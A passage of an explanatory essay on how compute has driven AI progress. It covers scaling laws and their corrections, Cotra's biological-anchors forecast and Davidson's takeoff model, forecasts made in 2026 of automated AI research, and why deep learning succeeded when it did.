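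The disagreement is largely about what counts as human knowledge. In 2019 Sutton objected to researchers who programmed in their own understanding, and he praised speech systems for learning from "huge training sets". By that standard language models clearly support the lesson, because the training process extracts the knowledge from text. If the text itself counts as human knowledge, language models are a mixed case, but so are speech and vision, two of Sutton's four original examples, because those systems learned from human transcripts and labels. Sutton therefore cannot use the broader definition against language models without also weakening those two examples.

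Language models also show how recently extra compute became easy to use. Karpathy, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), recalled that around 2011 progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and that he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. He changed his mind after GPT-3, because training a larger model was enough to improve performance on many tasks. Sutton, however, told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years.

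## What did scaling laws add?

Scaling laws added an estimate of how much a given increase in compute should help, which Sutton's bitter lesson, a generalisation about the past, doesn't provide. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or parameters grow. Researchers fit it to many small training runs, then use it to predict the error of a larger run before paying for it. If the larger run's error doesn't match the prediction, the formula was wrong.

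### The first power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. The team, at the Chinese internet company Baidu, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they trained networks on larger and larger slices of a dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time, until the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. In all four tasks the error followed a power law:

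error = k × (amount of data)^−b

The exponent b sets how quickly error falls as data grows. Earlier theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but most of those the team measured were between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent was 0.31 for naming the object in an ImageNet picture, so halving the error takes about nine times as many pictures. It was only 0.066 for predicting the next word, so halving the error would take about 39,000 times as much text.

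Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not change the exponent. The team expected the improvement from adding data to stop eventually, because some examples are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, though none of their real tasks had reached that point.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended the method to model size and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured error as the loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text.

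In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few per cent. They saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Gwern's extrapolation from GPT-3 to human-level text prediction relied on a curve of this kind.

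### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with larger models. They trained more than 400, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Training compute C follows from the count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

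C ≈ 6ND

The constants published in the Chinchilla paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in that paper and refitted the formula. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors traced the problem to fitting software that had stopped too early.

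These constants show what ten times more compute buys. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the formula gives:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

With ten times the compute, a developer could make both the model and the dataset 3.16 times as large (3.16 × 3.16 ≈ 10):

L = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211

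The loss falls by only 2.7%, but the part above the floor falls by a third. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and the floor corresponds to 16.2%. Halving the part above the floor takes about 49 times the compute, which is roughly two and a half years' growth if training compute grows fivefold a year.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a prediction about DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. Their fits implied that the same compute would have produced a better model if DeepMind had made it at least four times smaller and trained it on far more text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. This is good evidence for the prediction,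 although the team had only two comparable runs at that scale and had also changed the procedure that adjusts the weights.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train small models on much more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run.

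### Why the two studies disagreed

Both studies found that loss falls smoothly with compute, but they disagreed about how to divide it between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. Given ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50 and advised increasing both about 3.2-fold.

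According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the first study influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 got.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, before the rate had come down, which made shorter training look worse than it was.

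Porian and colleagues tested that explanation by reproducing the first study and correcting one thing at a time. The original exponent was 0.88 before Kaplan and colleagues adjusted it. The table gives the results on one of two datasets. Each row adds a correction to those above it, except where stated.

| Set-up | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the first study | 0.84 |
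| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings to each model size, without lowering the rate | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule made little difference. The main errors came from small models. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for large models but by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises at the start of training, was so long that small models needed extra text just to finish it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of data, which made it look as though data should grow slowly as compute increased.

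Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also traced the disagreement to counting errors in small models. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embedding parameters, the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers. These make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song left them out of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, simulated models in the earlier study's size range, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations differ on how much each error contributed, but both support the later study's advice.

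The episode also shows the risk of extrapolating. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI applied their result to one more than a hundred times as large. Their formula was also a power law with no minimum loss above zero, so it predicts that ten times the compute will lower the loss by 11% at any scale, whereas the corrected formula predicts a 2.7% reduction at Chinchilla's scale. Even a formula that includes a minimum can be inaccurate outside the range it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fitted one large set of training runs almost perfectly, but its error was about three times as large for runs far outside the fitting range as for runs within it.

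### What a scaling law cannot show

A scaling law describes one method applied to one kind of data. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on the vocabulary and how they divided text into tokens, so they had no fundamental meaning. The best split between parameters and data seems to carry over better, since Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same one for web text and computer code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study which found that this split depends on the quality of the text, with models needing fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better.

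The curves also do not show that methods are unimportant. Hestness and colleagues trained networks to predict characters, using either Adam or an older method of adjusting the weights. Adam gave an error about 5% lower, with almost the same exponent. On their curve, getting the same improvement from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much text. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a 5% lower loss takes about 2.8 times the compute. Because scaling curves are so shallow, a small improvement in method can replace a large amount of compute. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher without extra compute.

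A smooth scaling curve is compatible with ideas mattering greatly. Kaplan and colleagues began measuring after Google researchers had invented the transformer, and their data can't be used to tell whether that invention depended on faster computers, luck or a few people's insight. Moravec had argued that more compute would help researchers find the right programs. Scaling laws provide strong evidence for a different claim, that compute improves a program someone has already found.

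The formula also gives no way to convert loss into ability, though the two have generally improved together. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falls in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But by the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, and nobody could have calculated from this that Chinchilla would score 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

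Later training can also change what a model can do without changing its loss. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but says it does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

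Scaling laws let compute-centric forecasters predict how far a model's loss will fall with more compute, rather than claim only that compute helps. Forecasters must still estimate what loss corresponds to the ability they care about, how much compute developers will use and how far methods will improve.

### Has scaling run out?

In late 2024, several news organisations reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. This began a long argument over whether scaling had run out. Some people meant that loss had stopped falling as predicted, while others meant that the next increase in compute was no longer worth its price. Smaller gains alone would not refute a scaling law, because the formula predicts them. It predicts that a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.053, and that a second tenfold increase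 lowers it by a further 0.035.

Ilya Sutskever, whose work on AlexNet had helped start the revival, gave the best-known version of the sceptical case in November 2025. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because they knew that a larger model trained on more data would be better, whereas research might produce nothing. But the supply of data is finite, and he did not believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to "the age of research again, just with big computers".

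Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people, who learn from much less data. This does not contradict the scaling laws, which predict loss rather than abilities. By the corrected formula, 100 times Chinchilla's compute would remove about 56% of the loss above the floor, but whether that would transform anything depends on the abilities models would gain. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He had a stake in the argument, since he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which he describes in the interview as a research company.

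Progress continued. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 that November, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that two models from late 2025 were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that let them handle much harder coding problems. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but it illustrates how gradual improvement can have sudden practical effects.

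These were all reasoning models, so their scores combine the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Evidence about pretraining itself came in November 2026, when a published chart of the loss of OpenAI's models over time showed it still falling. Raschka took this as confirmation that pretraining had not reached a plateau, though he said he would still like to see the loss plotted against training FLOP.

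Anthropic, at least, did not always need enormous training runs to build better models. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Kaplan and co-founded the company, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. This fits Sutskever's expectation that research would matter more again. It is weaker evidence that compute mattered less, because the figure covers single training runs and leaves out the experiments that produced the better methods.

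## How well have forecasts built on compute done?

Scaling laws alone cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive, because they do not show how much compute it would take to train. Two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated that amount from the computation that brains and evolution have performed. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Her technical advisers were Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's *AI and compute*, and Paul Christiano.

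Cotra's report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. By 2026 most people in the debate expected it sooner. Reviewers have concluded that Cotra was roughly right about compute and far too pessimistic about algorithmic progress.

### The biological anchors model

Cotra's model compares two quantities that change over time:

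compute required = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods since 2020

compute affordable = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

TAI becomes possible in the year when the affordable compute reaches the requirement. Since nobody knew the requirement, Cotra used six comparisons, or anchors. Three of them imagine a neural network about as powerful as a human brain and differ in its horizon, which is how long the network must act before the training program can tell whether it did well. A longer horizon makes each training example more expensive:

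training compute = FLOP per second of activity × horizon in seconds × number of examples

The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor, and how quickly she expected better methods to halve it.

| Anchor | Comparison | Median with 2020 methods | Halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation while growing up | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years |
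| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in weeks to years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years |

The lifetime figure is about 10,000 times the computation a brain would perform in 32 years at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which leaves a large margin for machines learning less efficiently than people. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

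Cotra based her halving times mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also capped total improvement by 2100 at 100-fold for the lifetime anchor and 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor.

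In forecasting affordable compute, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. After that it would double about every two years until 2040, with an eventual ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Computing would also keep getting cheaper.

Epoch AI, in its guide to the model, describes it as treating compute as a key bottleneck, so that forecasters can work with a measurable quantity instead of a vague question about dates. Holden Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative, with caveats, in a summary on his blog Cold Takes. He had a stake in the forecast because he helped run Open Philanthropy.

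### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, hardware and methods improve at rates that do not depend on how good AI has become. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lets AI contribute to its own development. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of economically valuable tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. This research makes effective compute grow faster, which allows AI to do even more of these tasks.

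Two assumptions largely determine how strong this loop is. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would need about 100 times as much effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and a further 10,000-fold increase to reach 100%. He also assumed that doubling the inputs to software research would yield 1.25 doublings of efficiency, or about a 2.4-fold gain. As Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, AI in the model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

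The feedback loop moved the median from 2053, on Alexander's reading of Cotra's report, to 2043. The change is modest because it matters little until AI can do a substantial share of research. Most of the wait still comes from the initial requirement and the growth of effective compute before that point.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, which mocked an imaginary Moravec, was mainly an attack on Cotra's report. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use compute so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when computers would use that much power. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make any calculation based on 2020 methods irrelevant. An engineer in 1900 could not have built a working aeroplane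 by buying more of what was then available, though an engineer in 1920 could have.

Mark Xu defended the approach by treating new methods as part of the trend. If one FLOP in 2030 achieves as much as N FLOP did with 2020 methods, and N grows smoothly, a forecaster can convert future compute into its 2020 equivalent without knowing what the new methods will be. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this conversion is always meaningful. If the 2020 methods stop improving beyond some scale, no reasonable amount of compute would make them match a later method, and N has no useful value. Kosoy granted that brains might still give an upper bound on the compute needed, as long as evolution had not found algorithms that researchers would miss.

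Xu's assumption has held up reasonably well for language models, where researchers have expressed many improvements as savings in compute. Kosoy's objection remains serious for larger changes of method, such as those between Rebel 6 and modern chess programs.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model's apparent complexity hid its dependence on a few assumptions. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander summarises this as the claim that Cotra had built a model around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford even an absurdly large requirement. Alexander replies that a forecast can assume a trend and still be useful by calculating when the trend reaches a given point.

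Moore's law mattered less than nostalgebraist supposed, because most of the recent growth in training compute came from increased spending. But he had also complained in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. Cotra herself had written that, of her four main inputs, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

### The missed growth rate

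In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer estimates. Alexander also applies the comparison to Cotra's report, since the two models share most of their assumptions. The table gives the yearly growth rates reported in Astral Codex Ten. The first figure for physical compute comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
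|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which explains part of the gap between forecast and actual physical compute. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of fivefold growth for frontier language models would widen that gap, but the two forecasts' largest error was still on algorithmic progress.

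Suppose that TAI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, roughly the distance that Alexander has in mind. The wait is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, effective compute reaches the target in about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Correcting only the figure for physical compute raises the growth in effective compute to 4.7-fold a year and shortens the wait to 18 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises it to 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years.

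A forecast that people admired for concentrating on compute therefore missed mainly on algorithmic progress. The attention to compute still made sense, since physical compute grew faster than algorithms improved, even on Epoch AI's figures. But a forecast's accuracy depends on all its inputs, and Cotra had studied algorithmic progress least. Better data may also explain part of the miss, since Epoch AI includes it in its threefold figure.

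Cotra's source and her adjustments both contributed to the error. The source's 16-month halving time equals growth of about 1.7-fold a year, well below threefold. Alexander explains that the measured rate can vary by a factor of ten between tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements. Cotra then lowered the rate further, to between 1.2-fold and 1.4-fold. Her caps on total progress were also too low if the newer estimates apply to TAI. At threefold a year, progress would reach the medium-horizon anchor's 1,000-fold cap in a little over six years, rather than by 2100.

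Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers bring Davidson's model to 2030, but in Crox's calculation Epoch's growth rate alone moved full automation only to late 2034, from 2040 in the online version of the model. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he judged that models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the average over his scenarios, some of which included a slowdown, was about 2030.

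Crox acknowledged that the figure of 2.5% was largely a judgement. It also replaced Davidson's brain-based requirement with an estimate of what existing AI systems could do. If Crox was right, the original model had overestimated the requirement about 5,000-fold, and this error mattered at least as much as the slow growth rate.

### Does the method deserve credit?

Alexander thinks Cotra's method deserves much credit despite the date it predicted. He argues that progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, that researchers have been able to measure improvements in methods as multiples of compute, and that correcting one parameter brings its forecast close to those made in 2026. He also argues that the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes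 the result.

The cancellation is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging estimates reduces error when each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but it isn't obvious that the computation done by every animal since the first neurons measures what an AI developer needs. The anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Crossing that range takes about 23 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 13 years at 10.7-fold, so the weights a forecaster gives the anchors can move the forecast date as much as the error in estimating algorithmic progress did.

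Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired Cotra's report, has recalled changing the values in her spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible, chiefly by lowering the compute requirement, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the date must come from the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to conclusions they already hold.

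Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both have a point. Kokotajlo's experience shows that the framework can help people locate their disagreement, in this case over the compute requirement, but not that brains are a good guide to the answer. Yudkowsky also came closer on the date, since he expected TAI well before 2050. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. According to Astral Codex Ten, deep learning did succeed quickly.

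Commentators still disagree about whether reasoning models have undermined the calculation. Alexander accepts that these models accelerated progress from 2024, but considers the effect too small to count as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Critics reply that reasoning models changed how developers turn compute into ability, which the anchors were supposed to capture. Cotra's model dealt only with training compute, while reasoning models also benefit from using more compute for each answer.

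Cotra did well compared with some other forecasters. Participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament expected spending to grow so slowly that GPT-4's estimated training cost that year, about $50 million, already exceeded their forecast for 2024. Putting their inputs into her model moves its median from about 2050 to about 2090. Cotra revised her own median to 2040 in 2022.

Cotra's stated uncertainty held up less well. Her original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress and the halving time of computing prices as fixed numbers instead of ranges. All these assessments compare Cotra's date with later forecasts, which could also be wrong.

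### Forecasts in late 2026

Newer models still use effective compute but largely no longer rely on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, predicts when AI will replace human programmers at a leading company. Its model sets an amount of effective compute that such a system would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that amount in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Their median forecasts in August 2026 ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

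A simplified version of the third method needs no figure for compute. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected full replacement at about 20 times, a gain of 19, and thought the gain was doubling every five months:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The calculation is transparent, but it relies partly on employees' own reports of their productivity, which may be too generous.

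By November the group had moved its forecasts earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months before, the probability of such a speed-up was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if developers don't deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. Most of their new methods extrapolate recent measurements of automation or research ability, not the growth of training compute.

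Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also argues from what AI can already do. He expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main evidence is how quickly AI learned to solve well-defined mathematical problems. He thinks such problems matter even more in AI research, where a laboratory can benefit from a method that makes training cheaper without understanding why it works. Christiano, who had advised Cotra in 2020, gave a one in three chance in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would arrive within a year if nobody slows development.

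These short forecasts depend on AI itself having caused much of the recent acceleration, which nostalgebraist disputes. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody attributed the earlier jump to AI programmers, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, the acceleration was a one-time step, and forecasters should not extrapolate from it. METR's researchers had spent three months inside Anthropic and could see evidence that the public index lacks, but their figure of 80% was still a guess.

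Compute now matters most in the argument over what happens after AI takes over AI research. For Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the central question is whether AI can keep improving itself at an accelerating rate with compute held fixed. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that automated research will come sooner, and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence.

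Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped to correct the Chinchilla formula, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that software improvements on a fixed stock of compute will set off such an explosion within three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and he expects a longer wait because software may soon need more chips and data to keep improving. In 2020, the growth of compute was the main reason to expect human-level AI within a few decades, but Erdil treats the limited supply of compute as a reason to expect it later than Patel or Kokotajlo does.

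## Could deep learning have succeeded earlier?

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about the progress of methods. In 2017, AlexNet's creators blamed the failures of neural networks in the 1980s on a lack of labelled data and computation, not on methods. If they were right, a researcher sent back to 1986 with modern hardware and ImageNet, but no new ideas, could have started the revival then. The evidence suggests that this researcher would have done very well at reading handwritten digits but had much more trouble with photographs.

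### Hinton's four reasons

Hinton, a co-author of the AlexNet paper, gave a longer list in his slides for a 2015 talk, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. He wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why backpropagation had failed in 1986, and gave four real reasons:

1. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. Computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the initial weights badly.
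4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity.

A forecaster can try to extrapolate the growth of resources such as data and computers, but good initial weights and a better non-linearity are ideas, which require almost no additional resources to use once someone has thought of them.

Hinton's numbers are rough. In a 2012 online lecture he had said that computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. He also mentioned the initial weights, but not the non-linearity. In the lecture he was explaining why researchers gave up on backpropagation in the 1990s, while in the slides he asked what was wrong in 1986. Computers improved a great deal between those dates, which probably explains some of the thousandfold difference, but not all of it.

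Hinton's emphasis also changed with the occasion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he reduced the ideas to "a few technical tricks". In the abstract of another talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed scarce labels and the difficulty of finding good weights, and did not mention slow computers.

Both of the ideas on the list address the same problem. As backpropagation works backwards from the output, it multiplies the error signal at each layer by a weight and by the slope of the non-linearity. The S-shaped functions of the 1980s are nearly flat at both ends, and the slope of one common choice, the logistic function, is never more than 1/4. In a chain of ten such neurons joined by weights of 1, the share of the signal that gets through is at most:

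(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001

The early layers then hardly learn. Smaller weights make the signal fade faster, and Hinton said in the 2012 lecture that the initial weights had typically been too small. Better initialisation uses weights large enough to keep the signal from fading, but not so large that the signal grows out of control. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Its slope is therefore 1 for positive inputs, so the signal passes through it without shrinking.

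### Old methods on new hardware

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much faster GPUs could train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. For a small layer, the GPU was 13 times as fast as a dual-core processor. For a layer with 45 million weights, it was 73 times as fast and processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. A four-layer network with almost 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The earlier deep belief networks they cited had fewer than 4 million parameters.

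Raina and colleagues measured speed but did not test whether the larger networks recognised anything better. They also had to redesign the programs to get that speed. When they multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers on the GPU, the arithmetic took 0.5% of the time, and moving the numbers in and out took the rest. They therefore kept all the weights in the GPU's memory and sent the examples in large batches.

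Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), at Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, tested the old methods more directly. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they asked whether deep networks trained with plain backpropagation really didn't work or just needed more training time. They used small random initial weights and an S-shaped non-linearity, with no convolution and no pre-training on unlabelled data. They trained and tested the networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

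Cireşan and colleagues' best network had five hidden layers (those between input and output) and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier systems, which had more complex designs, misread 39 and 40. Training took 114.5 hours on one graphics card. The card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. The researchers concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

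The old non-linearity and simple random weights were thus good enough for digits. In his 2015 slides, Hinton also accepted that deep networks can train without first learning from unlabelled data, though he thought this step helped a lot when labels were scarce. Many researchers had believed the step was essential, and this mistake was part of what held them back.

But the Lugano network also relied on distortions of the training images that people had designed using their knowledge of handwriting. Before each pass, the program rotated, stretched and warped every image, partly to imitate the unsteady movements of a hand, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. A convolutional network trained with similar distortions had made only 40 mistakes in 2003, before researchers began training neural networks on GPUs. The extra compute thus allowed a crude design to beat a better one by five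 digits in 10,000. The team's deepest network, with nine narrower hidden layers, made 44 mistakes, so the experiment does not show that the old methods worked well at much greater depth.

The kind of hardware may have mattered as much as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that ordinary processors were badly suited to neural networks because training multiplies large tables of numbers, which the processor must keep fetching from memory. She blames incompatible hardware for much of the delay between the invention of backpropagation and its success, and calls the arrival of suitable chips a "fluke", since GPUs were made for another purpose. Her claim that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors is too strong, because LeCun had done so by 1989. But if she is right about the fluke, forecasters could not have used a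 trend in general computing speed to predict when suitable chips would appear.

### How old the ideas were

Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, traces most of the ideas behind AlexNet to long before the revival. By his account, Kunihiko Fukushima introduced ReLUs in 1969 and the basic convolutional network in 1979. Seppo Linnainmaa published backpropagation in 1970, though not for neural networks, and a forerunner of dropout appeared in 1990. A 1971 paper described a network that had eight layers, like AlexNet, but was trained by a different method.

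Under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", Schmidhuber argues that these old algorithms could not have achieved their recent successes without better computers. He estimates that compute has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. Between 1986 and 2012, that makes:

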